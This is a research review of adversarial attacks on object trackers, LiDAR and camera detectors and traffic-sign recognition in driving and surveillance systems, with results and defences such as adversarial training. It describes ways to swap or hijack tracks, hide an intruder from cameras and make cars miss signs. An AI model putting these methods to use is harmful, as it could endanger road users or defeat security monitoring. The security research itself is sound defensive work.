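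One attack targeted ByteTrack, which matches by position, and FairMOT, which also compares appearance. FairMOT describes each person by a list of 512 numbers and keeps a running average for every track. The attack changes the picture so that two people's descriptions each resemble the other's average, and where necessary it also moves their detected centres.

The running average helps explain why the exchange lasts. If each update keeps 90% of the old average and takes 10% from the new match (again an assumed value), the wrong person accounts for 34% of the average after four wrong matches and 88% after 20. Once the attack ends, the tracker keeps updating each track with the wrong person's real appearance, so later frames reinforce the error.

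Lin and colleagues report success rates above 95% with an average of about four attacked frames. Hiding a person for as many as 20 frames had a success rate of barely 90%, still far above the 25% for hiding cars in 2019. One possible reason for the difference is that neighbours in a crowd can take over a hidden person's track, but the two studies also used different trackers and attack lengths.

They also found that tracker hijacking was much less effective against ByteTrack than their own method, especially in crowds. *ControlLoc* later hijacked ByteTrack in about 99% of cases, but it used better patches and its clips showed vehicles, and success rates for one kind of scene are a poor guide to those for another.

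Swapping tracks between people also avoids the limits that R and H impose. People and tracks still match one to one, so no track expires and no new track has to go through probation.

### Trackers that follow an image instead of a prediction

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) introduced AttrackZone, which extended the attack to Siamese trackers, a different type that does not estimate velocity. A Siamese tracker follows a single object by comparing a stored picture of it with the new frame. It produces a heatmap of the areas that probably belong to the object and places the box there.

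AttrackZone projects a faint pattern of light onto surfaces around the target. The light raises the heatmap values in the direction the adversary wants, which moves the tracker's box away from the real object. Before projecting, AttrackZone uses three-dimensional scene data to exclude places where the light would have no effect, such as the sky or glass. In a surveillance system, an adversary could conceal an intruder by moving the box out of a restricted area, or set off a false alarm by moving it into one.

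The attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases on the trackers' own test videos and in 91.1% on simulated scenes. In real scenes, the average success rate was between 80.8% and 89%, depending on whether the adversary prepared the patterns in advance or calculated them on the spot. The attack took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average. However, between 63% and 82% of the surroundings had to be suitable for projection, so open spaces would probably protect a target.

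Neither line of attack transfers to the type of tracker the other targets. Muller and colleagues attribute the 2019 result to a flaw in SORT-type trackers, which keep reporting a track after losing its object. Siamese trackers do not have this flaw. Ma and colleagues argue that AttrackZone would fail against a tracker that follows many objects, because such a tracker requires each box to overlap the previous ones. A Siamese tracker has no such strict limit, so its box can move further in one step.

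The teams also disagree about which type of tracker matters as a target. Muller and colleagues call Siamese trackers the most prevalent type and cite their use in security cameras and robots. Ma and colleagues knew of no driving system that uses a Siamese tracker directly, and objected that a projector usually works only at night. Both claims can be true if AttrackZone mainly threatens surveillance.

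### Walking a path that confuses the match

All these attacks alter what the camera sees. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that leaves the image unaltered and the detector's output correct. The attacker, whom the system is already tracking, moves in a way meant to transfer her track to someone else. If she succeeds, a system that was following a suspect would follow a bystander instead.

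During association, the tracker pairs predicted boxes with detected boxes by choosing the set of pairs with the best total match. If an attacker suddenly changes speed near another walker, the wrong set can match better. Suppose both people walk to the right and have boxes of the same size, 100 pixels wide. The tracker expects the attacker at 90 pixels, but she speeds up and the detector finds her at 120. The tracker expects the other walker at 104, and the detector finds him at 100.

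| Pairing | Attacker's box | Other walker's box | Total IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 pixels off, IoU 0.54 | 4 pixels off, IoU 0.92 | 1.46 |
| Exchanged | 16 pixels off, IoU 0.72 | 10 pixels off, IoU 0.82 | 1.54 |

The tracker swaps the two people, although each detection is exactly right. If it had predicted the other walker's position perfectly, the correct pairing would have had the higher total IoU, 1.54 against 1.48. With a perfect prediction for the target, the correct pairing always scores at least as high as the swapped one, because 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning the distance between two boxes is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The attacker therefore depends, under pure IoU matching, on small errors in the prediction for her target, which are common because people do not walk at a constant speed.

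Wang and colleagues first used a program to calculate the attacker's path in the driving simulator CARLA, which supplied exact bounding boxes. The program had complete information about the SORT tracker, and the attack succeeded in all 100 trials of each of three scenarios. They then replayed the same paths to five other trackers. In a separate experiment, people tried simple speed changes in front of real cameras without knowing which tracker would process the video.

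The table gives the results for a fixed surveillance camera. The second figure in each cell is the rate at which tracks switched from one person to the other when two people crossed paths without an attack.

| Tracker | Calculated path, simulation | Real people, similar clothes | Real people, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% / 0% | 30% / 8% | 32.5% / 6% |
| ByteTrack | 89% / 0% | 40% / 12% | 30% / 8% |
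| OC-SORT | 92% / 0% | 27.5% / 6% | 32.5% / 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% / 0% | 45% / 14% | 22.5% / 10% |
| BoT-SORT | 74% / 0% | 6.5% / 4% | 5% / 2% |
| StrongSORT | 84% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The first four trackers were clearly vulnerable to ordinary people, though far less than to a calculated path. The gap is larger than it looks, because a simulated attack counted only if it permanently exchanged both tracks, while a real one counted if either person took over the other's track. The simulation also did not show StrongSORT's resistance. In the real experiments, StrongSORT failed only when two similarly dressed people walked alongside a moving car, and then in 15% of attempts.

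The last three trackers in the table compare appearance as well as position. Different clothes halved the attack's success rate against Deep OC-SORT but made little difference to the trackers that use only position. However, comparing appearance isn't a safe remedy by itself. The attack succeeded in 50% to 75% of attempts against DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies on appearance and uses motion only to exclude unlikely matches. DeepSORT also made the same error in 22.5% to 40% of crossings without an attack.

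### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Required access | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, Jia and colleagues | Detector's internals and tracker's settings | None in the original study |
| Exchange in a crowd, Lin and colleagues | Model's internals and control of the video frames | None |
| Projected light, Muller and colleagues | Camera's location, a similar view of the scene and any open-source Siamese tracker | Real scenes, 80.8% to 89% |
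| Monitor on a car, Ma and colleagues | Detector's internals and the minimum IoU for a match | Real vehicle, 79% |
| Changes of speed, Wang and colleagues | Camera's location and sight of the target | Real people, 0% to 45% on the six trackers |

The exchange in a crowd is the least practical of these attacks because it requires control of the video frames, and anyone with that control could replace the recording. The monitor attack needs white-box access to the detector but little knowledge of the tracker. According to Ma and colleagues, the minimum IoU is similar in most trackers, so an adversary could use a general value.

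Walking requires no technical access, and defences that look for altered images cannot detect it. But it is the least reliable method, and a failed attempt may alert the target. A robot could follow a calculated path more accurately than a person, but it would need the camera's exact geometry and continuous measurements of the target's position.

### What a defender can change inside the tracker

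Lowering R shortens the life of a hijacked track but makes it easier to simply hide an object. With R = 5, the false track lasts a sixth of a second instead of 2 seconds, but an attacker needs to hide the object for only five frames in a row. Lowering H gives the real object a new track sooner, but also lets a false object be tracked after fewer detections. Hijacking success rates don't reflect this tradeoff, because they count any lost match as a success, however brief its effects.

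Ma and colleagues suggest treating unmatched tracks more strictly, for example by considering the tracker's confidence in each one. The planner could then give less weight to a track that has just changed velocity and lost its object. They did not test this, and they warn that it could cause errors in normal use. A pedestrian who turns and then disappears behind a van also produces a track that changes velocity and loses its object.

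A better motion model may help against some attacks. StrongSORT gives more weight to detections with higher confidence scores, and Wang and colleagues think this partly explains why it resisted attacks by human walkers. But *ControlLoc* hijacked it in 97.5% of cases, possibly because an adversary who controls the detector can also give the false box a high score. Wang and colleagues add that tuning a tracker to unusual movements may make it mistake one person for another more often when nobody is attacking.

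Some newer trackers replace the separate steps of prediction and matching with a learned description of each object, called a query, that they pass from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacks these queries. With simulated physical effects such as blur and noise, the attack lowered association accuracy, a score for keeping each object on its own track, by 8 to 9 points. It did more damage in dense crowds, where the tracker depends most on its queries. The simulation does not show whether an adversary could produce these effects in front of a real camera.

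## Which weaknesses carry over from simulation to real objects, from 2019

Many of the attacks described so far succeeded on recordings or simulated scenes that researchers had altered by computer. Attacks with physical objects are harder because a real sensor may not record the object as the simulation predicted, the target may use a different detector, and later stages of the pipeline may correct the error before a vehicle acts on it.

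### Four tests between a simulation and the road

Four successive tests show whether a detector's failure in simulation can make a vehicle dangerous. In the recorded-data test, the detector must fail when researchers insert an adversarial object into sensor recordings or simulated scenes. The physical test repeats this with a real object in front of a real sensor. In the transfer test, the object must also defeat a detector other than the one the attacker used to develop it. In the system test, the error must change what the whole system does, for example by making a car drive past a stop sign.

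Some researchers depart from this order and run the system test entirely in a simulator, which shows that an error could matter but not that anyone can produce it on a road.

Every test needs a control, such as an ordinary object in the same place. Detectors miss ordinary objects too, and without a control, misses that would have happened anyway count as successes for the attacker.

### A printed object that a laser scanner misses

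A LiDAR scanner measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to return, which gives a cloud of points on the surfaces they hit. Colours and printed patterns hardly affect the timing, so a patch designed to fool cameras should have little effect. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) changed an object's shape instead.

They attacked the perception module of Baidu's Apollo, which divides the ground into a grid and describes each cell by eight values, such as the number of points in it and the height of the highest one. A neural network scores the cells, and the software joins high-scoring cells into candidate obstacles. It keeps a candidate only if the average confidence of its cells is above 0.1 and it contains more than three points.

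Counting points in cells is a problem for an attacker who uses gradients. If a point moves slightly within its cell, the count stays the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to change the shape. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation in which each point belongs partly to neighbouring cells. In one dimension, a point 30% of the way from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next adds 0.7 to the first count and 0.3 to the second, so every small movement has an effect. They also tried a black-box search, which made random changes to the shape, kept the few most successful versions and repeated the process.

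They tested objects of two sizes in 45 simulated placements each.

| Attacker's access | Smaller object missed | Larger object missed |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Black-box | 28 of 45 (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The black-box search did almost as well on the smaller object, so keeping the model secret would have given little protection.

A moving car scans an object from many positions, so the team next optimised a single object for a range of them. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 96 of 100 new placements at distances of up to 50 centimetres and in 91 of 100 between 50 centimetres and a metre. They then printed the object at full size, drove a car with a LiDAR scanner past it, and ran the recordings through Apollo. Apollo missed the printed object in all 36 frames but detected a plain box of the same size in 12 of 18.

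Comparison with the box shows that the printed object's shape mattered, but Apollo also missed the box, an ordinary object, a third of the time. Successive frames from a drive look alike, so 36 misses are much weaker evidence than misses on 36 separate drives would be. Still, a tracker could not have made up for these misses, because it needs detections to start a track. The printed object passed the physical test, but Cao and colleagues did not try it on another detector or find out whether a car would have braked for it.

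### What an ordinary object does in the same place

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* that such attacks have been hard to compare because of inconsistent set-ups and unpublished code. They propose a common procedure and apply it to five detectors. In their version, the adversary attaches an object to a car to hide the car from the detector. The control is the same object before optimisation.

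They optimised the objects on KITTI, a collection of recorded street scenes, and tested them both there and on scans from the CARLA driving simulator. They measured success as the percentage by which average precision fell. On KITTI, for example, PointPillars fell 44%, from 77.6 to about 43. The table gives the losses for the other four detectors with one of the team's two main optimised versions.

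| Detector | KITTI, control | KITTI, optimised | CARLA, control | CARLA, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15% | 35% | 48% | 56% |
| PV-RCNN | 22% | 32% | 41% | 39% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| SECOND | 10% | 17% | 47% | 46% |

On the street recordings, optimisation increased the loss by 8 to 20 percentage points. In the simulator, it added 8 points for PointRCNN and nothing for the other three detectors, although the total losses were larger. Judging by the control, almost any object of that size in that place might have caused the 46% loss for SECOND, so this loss does not prove that the optimised shape transferred from KITTI to CARLA.

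Some of the loss on KITTI also comes from the benchmark's tolerance. Cheng and colleagues counted a car as found only if its box reached an IoU of 0.7, so a box with the wrong height can count as a miss, even though a car that brakes for an obstacle of the wrong height is still safe. When they compared the boxes from above, which ignores height, the control's effect on Voxel R-CNN dropped from 11% to 1%, and the optimised object's from 30% to 15%. In CARLA the two measures were much closer, so more of the detections there had probably disappeared or moved sideways.

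In the transfer test, an object made for PointRCNN reduced PointPillars' average precision by up to 57%, more than the object made for PointPillars did. Objects made for Voxel R-CNN reduced the other detectors' scores by 9% to 25%, about the same as the control (10% to 26%), so optimising their shape had little effect on those detectors.

For PointPillars, the most vulnerable of the five detectors, the optimised object did reduce detection more than an ordinary control object in simulated traffic. In a scene where another car cuts in, average precision was 0.61 without an object, 0.58 with the control and 0.33 with the optimised object. When the team added noise to the scans, the figures were 0.73, 0.41 and 0.19. The noise made the control far more harmful, and without it a tester would have called the control harmless. The team measured only detection in these scenes, not how the car drove.

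Cheng and colleagues also printed one object and showed that it worked on a small car in front of a real scanner. They conclude that simulation can substitute for physical tests, but one demonstration is weak evidence for this, and they give no physical success rate. Their simulation also set the strength of every returning laser pulse to zero to isolate the effect of shape, but a real scanner records that strength and detectors can use it.

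If an ordinary object does as much damage as an optimised one, the adversary needs no access to the model, only a suitable place to put the object. Cheng and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind by Zhu and colleagues (2021), who misled LiDAR perception by placing objects in the scene. Zhu and colleagues ask in their title whether "arbitrary objects" are enough, and the control results suggest that they may be for some detectors, at least in a simulator.

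### Camera, laser scanner and memory combined

Many cars combine cameras with LiDAR and keep several past scans, so one sensor or an earlier scan might reveal what another misses. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdvMTO* by inserting a traffic cone into nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings. They changed the cone's colours and, for detectors with LiDAR, slightly changed its shape. The cone stayed in one place while the recording car moved, and their program calculated separately how it would have appeared in each camera image and each past scan.

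An attack succeeded if the detector's confidence in the cone fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. The best version for each detector succeeded in 100% of cases on DeepInteraction and 81% on BEVFusion, which both combine camera and LiDAR data, and in 85% on BEVFormer, which uses cameras and a memory of earlier frames.

Cui and colleagues then gave the two combined detectors the altered cone through only one sensor, while the other sensor showed the original.

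| Sensor that showed the altered cone | DeepInteraction | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 181 of 181 | 44 of 180 |
| LiDAR only | 51 of 181 | 116 of 180 |
| Both | 181 of 181 | 148 of 180 |

DeepInteraction failed to detect the cone every time the camera view changed, even though the LiDAR still recorded an ordinary cone. BEVFusion relied more on LiDAR. A second sensor therefore protects a car only if the detector gives that sensor enough weight for the object.

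BEVFormer's memory of earlier frames gave it some protection when those frames showed the original cone. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases when only the current frame showed the altered cone, compared with 86% when every frame did. A real altered object would appear in every frame, so tests that change only the current frame can make an attack look weaker than it is.

A shortcut in the simulation can have an even larger effect. For BEVFusion, the same altered cone succeeded in 82% of cases with the team's full calculation, but in 59% with a simpler one that copied the current LiDAR view of the cone into all the past scans.

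As a control, the study also tested random colour changes that altered the picture as much as the optimised ones, and the detectors' average confidence rose slightly. The effect therefore came from the optimised pattern, unlike much of what Cheng and colleagues measured in CARLA.

The success rates apply only where the detectors recognised the original cone, which all three did in only 181 of the 450 candidate placements in the test recordings. A change of view also weakened some attacks, as the sceptics of 2017 had expected. For BEVFormer, Cui and colleagues made a version of the cone for several viewing angles, all at one distance. The detector's average confidence was 0.07 at that distance, but it rose to 0.60, well above the threshold, when the cone was 3.5 metres further away. They inserted every cone digitally and made a separate version for each detector, so *AdvMTO* passed only the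 recorded-data test.

### When a missed stop sign changes nothing

A detector error does not necessarily change what a vehicle does. The tracker may continue to track the object, or the error may occur when the car is still too far away to need to react or already too close to react in time. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how often existing attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign.

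Researchers printed altered signs, filmed them from the roadway at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found the signs in each stretch of road. They then simulated a car that missed signs at the measured rates, using a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers for the rest of the pipeline. At 25 to 35 miles an hour, and wherever the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign, none of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation.

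At 30 miles an hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from one of the altered signs, YOLOv3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames. The system was already tracking the sign when the car reached its braking distance, so later misses made no difference.

The 71.2% per-frame success rate often quoted with this result overstates how much the most successful attack affected its detector, YOLOv2, and so makes the gap between detector and vehicle look enormous. The rate is an average over nine stretches of road, five of them beyond 20 metres, where every miss counted as a success. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* also lists how often YOLOv2 found the unaltered sign, which it never detected beyond 20 metres. Scored in the same way, the unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the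 altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack on YOLOv2 thus failed largely because it had little effect on the detector, which left the tracker little to correct.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which a missed detection can still affect braking. They printed and filmed the new signs in the same way.

| Detector | Misses over all distances, original and redesigned | Misses at critical distances, original and redesigned | Violations with the redesigned sign |
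|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71%, 88% | 33%, 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53%, 70% | 34%, 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 |
| YOLOv5 | 41%, 62% | 27%, 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30, 100% at 35 |

Across these six cases, violations rose from none to an average of about 70%. The miss rate at critical distances changed far more than the overall rate, so it better predicts what the car will do. A slower car is harder to fool because it can stop in a shorter distance, so the attack has to keep working closer to the sign, where it was usually weaker. At 25 miles an hour, the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations until the team added another adjustment.

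The first result, in which the original attacks caused no violations, depended partly on the pipeline's settings. At 35 miles an hour, with a tracker that dropped lost objects after five frames, the original attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 50% of runs when the car braked gently and in none when it braked hard.

The results for pedestrians differed from those for stop signs. A simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing an existing adversarial pattern in about 47% of runs, and one wearing the redesigned pattern in 82%. The highest collision rates with the original pattern came from YOLOv2, which could not detect a stop sign beyond 20 metres. Some of those collisions might have happened without the pattern, but the results include no pedestrian in ordinary clothes for comparison.

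The simulation may also have made the car perform better than it would on the road, because it dropped detections independently at the measured rate. Real misses cluster, which makes a tracker more likely to lose the object. Wang and colleagues say the effect on real vehicles remains unclear.

### Road tests of commercial cars

Commercial cars are harder to attack because an attacker cannot inspect their detectors and has to rely on attacks transferring from other models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success, with altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. Because the result comes from a single system, it is weak evidence about others.

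Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced the three published attacks that had hidden signs, in physical tests, from detectors the attacks weren't developed on. They developed each attack on two public detectors and tested it on stop signs and speed-limit signs, for a total of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. They drove towards each sign three times and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

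The car displayed the sign every time in 28 combinations and never in the other two, for an overall attack success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% on other detectors. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, never worked. Both successes involved the stop-sign function of one car, which recognised every altered speed-limit sign. The team informed the car's manufacturer.

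Three runs are too few to show much about any one combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time still fails three times in a row in 5% of cases. But the attacks failed in all 84 runs across the 28 combinations, which leaves little doubt that they seldom transfer to such cars. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate assumes that every car from a brand behaves like the one tested, which is doubtful because even two functions of a single car behaved differently.

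Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars' memory was the explanation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as though the sign were there. A tracker usually drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

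This kind of memory makes hiding a sign much harder and inventing one much easier. Suppose that the car has m separate chances to memorise a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, whereas a false sign has to appear only once:

hiding: xᵐ

false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

| Success at each chance | Real sign stays hidden, m = 5 | False sign appears, m = 5 |
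|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99% |
| 95% | 77% | over 99% |

An average success rate of 50% can therefore mean almost certain failure or almost certain success, depending on what the adversary wants. When the team applied a version of this formula to printed signs and six public detectors, the average success rate of the hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. One method can both hide a real sign and create a false one, and its calculated success rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creating. The tests on real cars covered only hiding, so the low 6.7% figure is not evidence about false signs.

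Memory explains only part of the result on the four cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks the team tried on it, and the only car that failed had memory. The cars may have better detectors than the public models, or detectors too different from those models for the attacks to transfer.

The low test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles an hour on an empty parking roof. A car takes 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed, but about 2 seconds at 30 miles an hour. If the car can memorise a sign in one second, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the attack succeeds 25% of the time at 5 miles an hour and 81% at 30. Faster tests could therefore give higher success rates, unless the attacks have no effect on the cars' detectors.

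These tests measured the output of a complete commercial product, which goes further than testing a detector alone, but they didn't measure how the car behaved. A missing dashboard symbol doesn't by itself make the car dangerous, because the driver can still see the sign.

### False obstacles and planners without a separate detector

Creating a false object is also easier when a brief success can set off a reaction. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) created false obstacles with a printed poster that resembles the road surface, and tested it with a camera on a purpose-built platform. In tests on KITTI scenes, the effect was strongest within a range of distances about one metre wide. Closer to the car, part of the poster could fall outside the picture, and further away it covered too few pixels. Such a narrow range would not work for an attack that had to hide something throughout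 an approach. A false obstacle might need to appear in only a few frames to start a track, though the study did not test whether a vehicle would brake.

Some newer driving systems use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, with no separate detector or tracker to absorb an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches against such planners on recorded drives. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases in which the planned path brought the car dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On the one drive the paper describes in detail, the patches caused more collisions but never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way. The patches were digital, and no car followed the altered paths.

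*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) discusses the finding that detector errors may have no effect on a complete system, and calls for tests on real hardware in which the vehicle's reaction changes what its sensors detect next. It also cites work in which patches on the road made vehicles with automated lane-keeping leave their lane before a driver could react. That result does not carry over directly to object detectors, because lane-keeping relies on the road markings that the patches disturb.

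### Simulated and physical success side by side

The table also includes two attacks on trackers from the previous section, because they have clear figures for both settings.

| Attack | Recorded or simulated success | Physical success | Furthest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered cone, Cui and colleagues | 81% to 100% of recognised cones | Not tested | Recorded data |
| Printed object, Cao and colleagues | 91% to 96% of new placements | Missed in 36 of 36 frames | Physical |
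| Object on a car, Cheng and colleagues | Average precision down 17% to 44% on KITTI | One demonstration | Transfer, on recordings |
| Changes of walking speed, Wang and colleagues | 74% to 100% | 0% to 45% | Transfer |
| Existing altered signs, Wang and colleagues | None | 2 of 30 combinations | Transfer, to one car's sign display |
| Monitor on a car, Ma and colleagues | 98% | 79% | System, in a simulator |
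| Redesigned stop signs, Wang and colleagues | None | Missed in 62% to 88% of frames | System, in a simulator |

The rates in different rows are not comparable, because some count frames and others count placements, clips or whole attempts. The loss from simulation to reality within each row ranges from none for the printed object to more than half for people who changed their walking speed. Much of this difference probably comes from how precisely each attack can be reproduced physically. A printed object keeps its calculated shape and a monitor shows the calculated picture, but a person can only approximate a calculated path.

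Both attacks that passed the system test combined physical evidence with a simulated car. None of the attacks in the table made a real car brake unnecessarily or fail to stop.

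## Repairing a blind spot and testing the repair

A defender who knows where a detector fails can retrain it, narrow the tolerance of the later stages, limit by design how much an attacker can change, or check the detector's output against other evidence. The best repair removes the cause, as mirrored padding did for the detector that missed the traffic light in a band near the top of the image. The cause is usually unknown, so the defender has to work from the failures alone. A proper test of the repair lets the adversary search again, this time against the repaired system.

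### Retraining on the failures that a search finds

A search in a simulator also produces labelled training images. Dreossi and colleagues used these in a 2018 method called counterexample-guided data augmentation. It stores each failure in a table with the scene settings that produced it, looks for settings that the failures share, and uses them to generate more training images. If a detector often misses dark cars at the left of the road, the new images would show many variations of dark cars there.

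The number of added images matters. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training images show a car in the blind spot. Adding 90 more raises the share of such images from 0.1% to about 1% and barely changes the rest of the training set. Adding 10,000 would make that position by far the most common, and the detector might start to report cars there when the road is empty.

A retrained detector may have learned to find objects in the blind spot, or it may only have memorised the added images. MetaOD's test did not show which had happened, because it measured only average precision over all objects. A workaround can also create a new blind spot, as Reynolds's did in the middle of the image.

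### Training against an attack

Adversarial training doesn't rely on a fixed set of failures, because an attack generates new ones throughout the training. In mathematical form, it looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)].

Here x is an image, y the correct boxes and labels, f the detector with weights θ, and L its error. The inner step finds the change δ, within a set limit, that increases the error most. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image.

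*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) alters training images in two ways at once. Each object in an image has a 50% chance of receiving an adversarial patch at a random place in its box. The place is random because a fixed one would reveal where the box is. The method divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half that most affect the detector's error. It also changes the whole image faintly, by at most 4 steps on a colour scale of 255.

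They trained Faster R-CNN this way and tested it against an adaptive attacker with white-box access. One attack put a patch on each person. The other two dressed simulated people in clothing printed with a repeating pattern or camouflage. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

| Training | Photographs, no attack | Patch | Simulated scenes, no attack | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
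|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT gave only partial protection. The new patch still lowered its score by 18 points, and the clothing lowered it by 32 and 36 points, though PBCAT's training had not included such clothing. Older attacks were much less effective. Two kinds of patch developed on the ordinary detector had reduced that detector's score to 31.7 and 54.4, but PBCAT scored 90.9 and 86.3 against them. A defender who tested only these patches would have thought the problem was almost solved.

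Training on patches alone gave no protection at all. In that version, Li and colleagues measured 35.4 against the new patch, slightly below the ordinary detector's 37.3, and less than 2 against either kind of clothing. Adding the faint changes raised the score against the patch to 72.8. The choice of squares mattered most for the clothing. (The paper gives PBCAT's score against patterned clothing as 60.2 in some tables and 63.3 in others, apparently for the same detector.)

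Protection also varied between detectors. FCOS scored only 26.0 against the camouflage, and the transformer-based DN-DETR scored 16.8 against the patterned clothing. Li and colleagues did not try the YOLO family because the method starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and none was available for YOLO.

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours when training used only faint changes. The physical evidence consists of four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The detector found the people in most frames, but the paper does not give detection rates. None of the tests moved an object to a position chosen to defeat the detector, so PBCAT's effect on positional blind spots is unknown.

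### When attacker and defender take turns

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch to hide people from YOLOv10, then retrained the detector on images containing that patch. They then optimised a new patch against the retrained detector and continued this cycle through five rounds of retraining. In different versions of the experiment, they added one or three patches per round and retrained the detector on only the latest patches or on all patches so far.

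Plain grey patches served as a control, because any patch hides part of a person. Average precision for people, averaged over several IoU thresholds, was 0.59 without patches and 0.52 with grey ones. In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and training on the latest patch only, the optimised patches lowered precision by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at worst. Each person had only a 50% chance of carrying a patch, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

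Retraining on the latest patches sometimes undid earlier repairs. When each round of training used three new patches, the detector learned to resist similar patches but resisted them less well after the next round. Training on all earlier patches as well solved this problem. For the same reason, a defender who retrains on placements found to fool the detector should probably keep the old ones in the training set.

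The retrained detectors did better on average than the original, but Bayer and colleagues found that none regained more than part of the accuracy that the next patch took away. Retraining did little harm to accuracy without patches, at least with one new patch per round, where it stayed at 0.58 or 0.59.

The researchers also tried the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO models that were not part of the contest. When the defender had trained only on the latest patches, the second round's patches did significantly more damage to these models than the first round's, although later patches became weaker again. Repairing one detector can therefore help an attacker build a better patch against other detectors.

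The set-up may have put the defender at a disadvantage. The training images contained patches 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of a person's box, but the test patches were 50% as wide, within the range for which the attacker had optimised them. Some of the remaining loss may come from this mismatch. Bayer and colleagues warn about such differences, and they could not tell whether further rounds would lead to a stable result. The attacker needed only about 3.5 hours per patch on one graphics card, whereas each of the defender's turns took 100 passes through COCO's training images.

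### The price of a tighter tolerance

Narrowing a tolerance seems simpler than retraining, but it may not even slow an attack, as the earlier example of a tracker with a stricter matching threshold showed. It can also cause false alarms in ordinary use. Thorne, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Online Geometric Change Detection via Scene Decomposition*, measured this for a robot that patrols a site with a LiDAR scanner and reports what has changed since its earlier visits.

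For each scanned point, the program calculates the average distance to the nearest few points in the other visit's map, and it marks the point as a possible change if that distance exceeds their threshold of 0.3 metres. This distance can be smaller than the distance the object moved. If a crate moves 0.2 metres, every point on it is 0.2 metres from its old position, so a densely scanned crate produces almost no distances above the threshold. If a long crate slides 0.5 metres along its own length, only the last 0.2 metres of it are more than 0.3 metres from the old surface. The program therefore misses movements smaller than the threshold and may detect only part of larger ones.

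The researchers arranged 4 changes on a short patrol and 18 on a long one, and processed each recording five times. They counted a changed object as fully detected if the program reported a change of the right kind within a metre of it and recovered more than 75% of its points.

| Threshold | Objects found whole | Small false changes per patrol | Large false changes per patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
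| 0.1 m | 88.9% | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 m | 83.1% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 m | 89.4% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 m | 88.1% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 m | 71.1% | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 metres quadrupled the false changes, from 4.1 to 17.0 per patrol, without finding more objects. Thorne and colleagues recommend a threshold above half the average spacing between scanned points. At a much lower threshold, ordinary gaps between points begin to look like changes.

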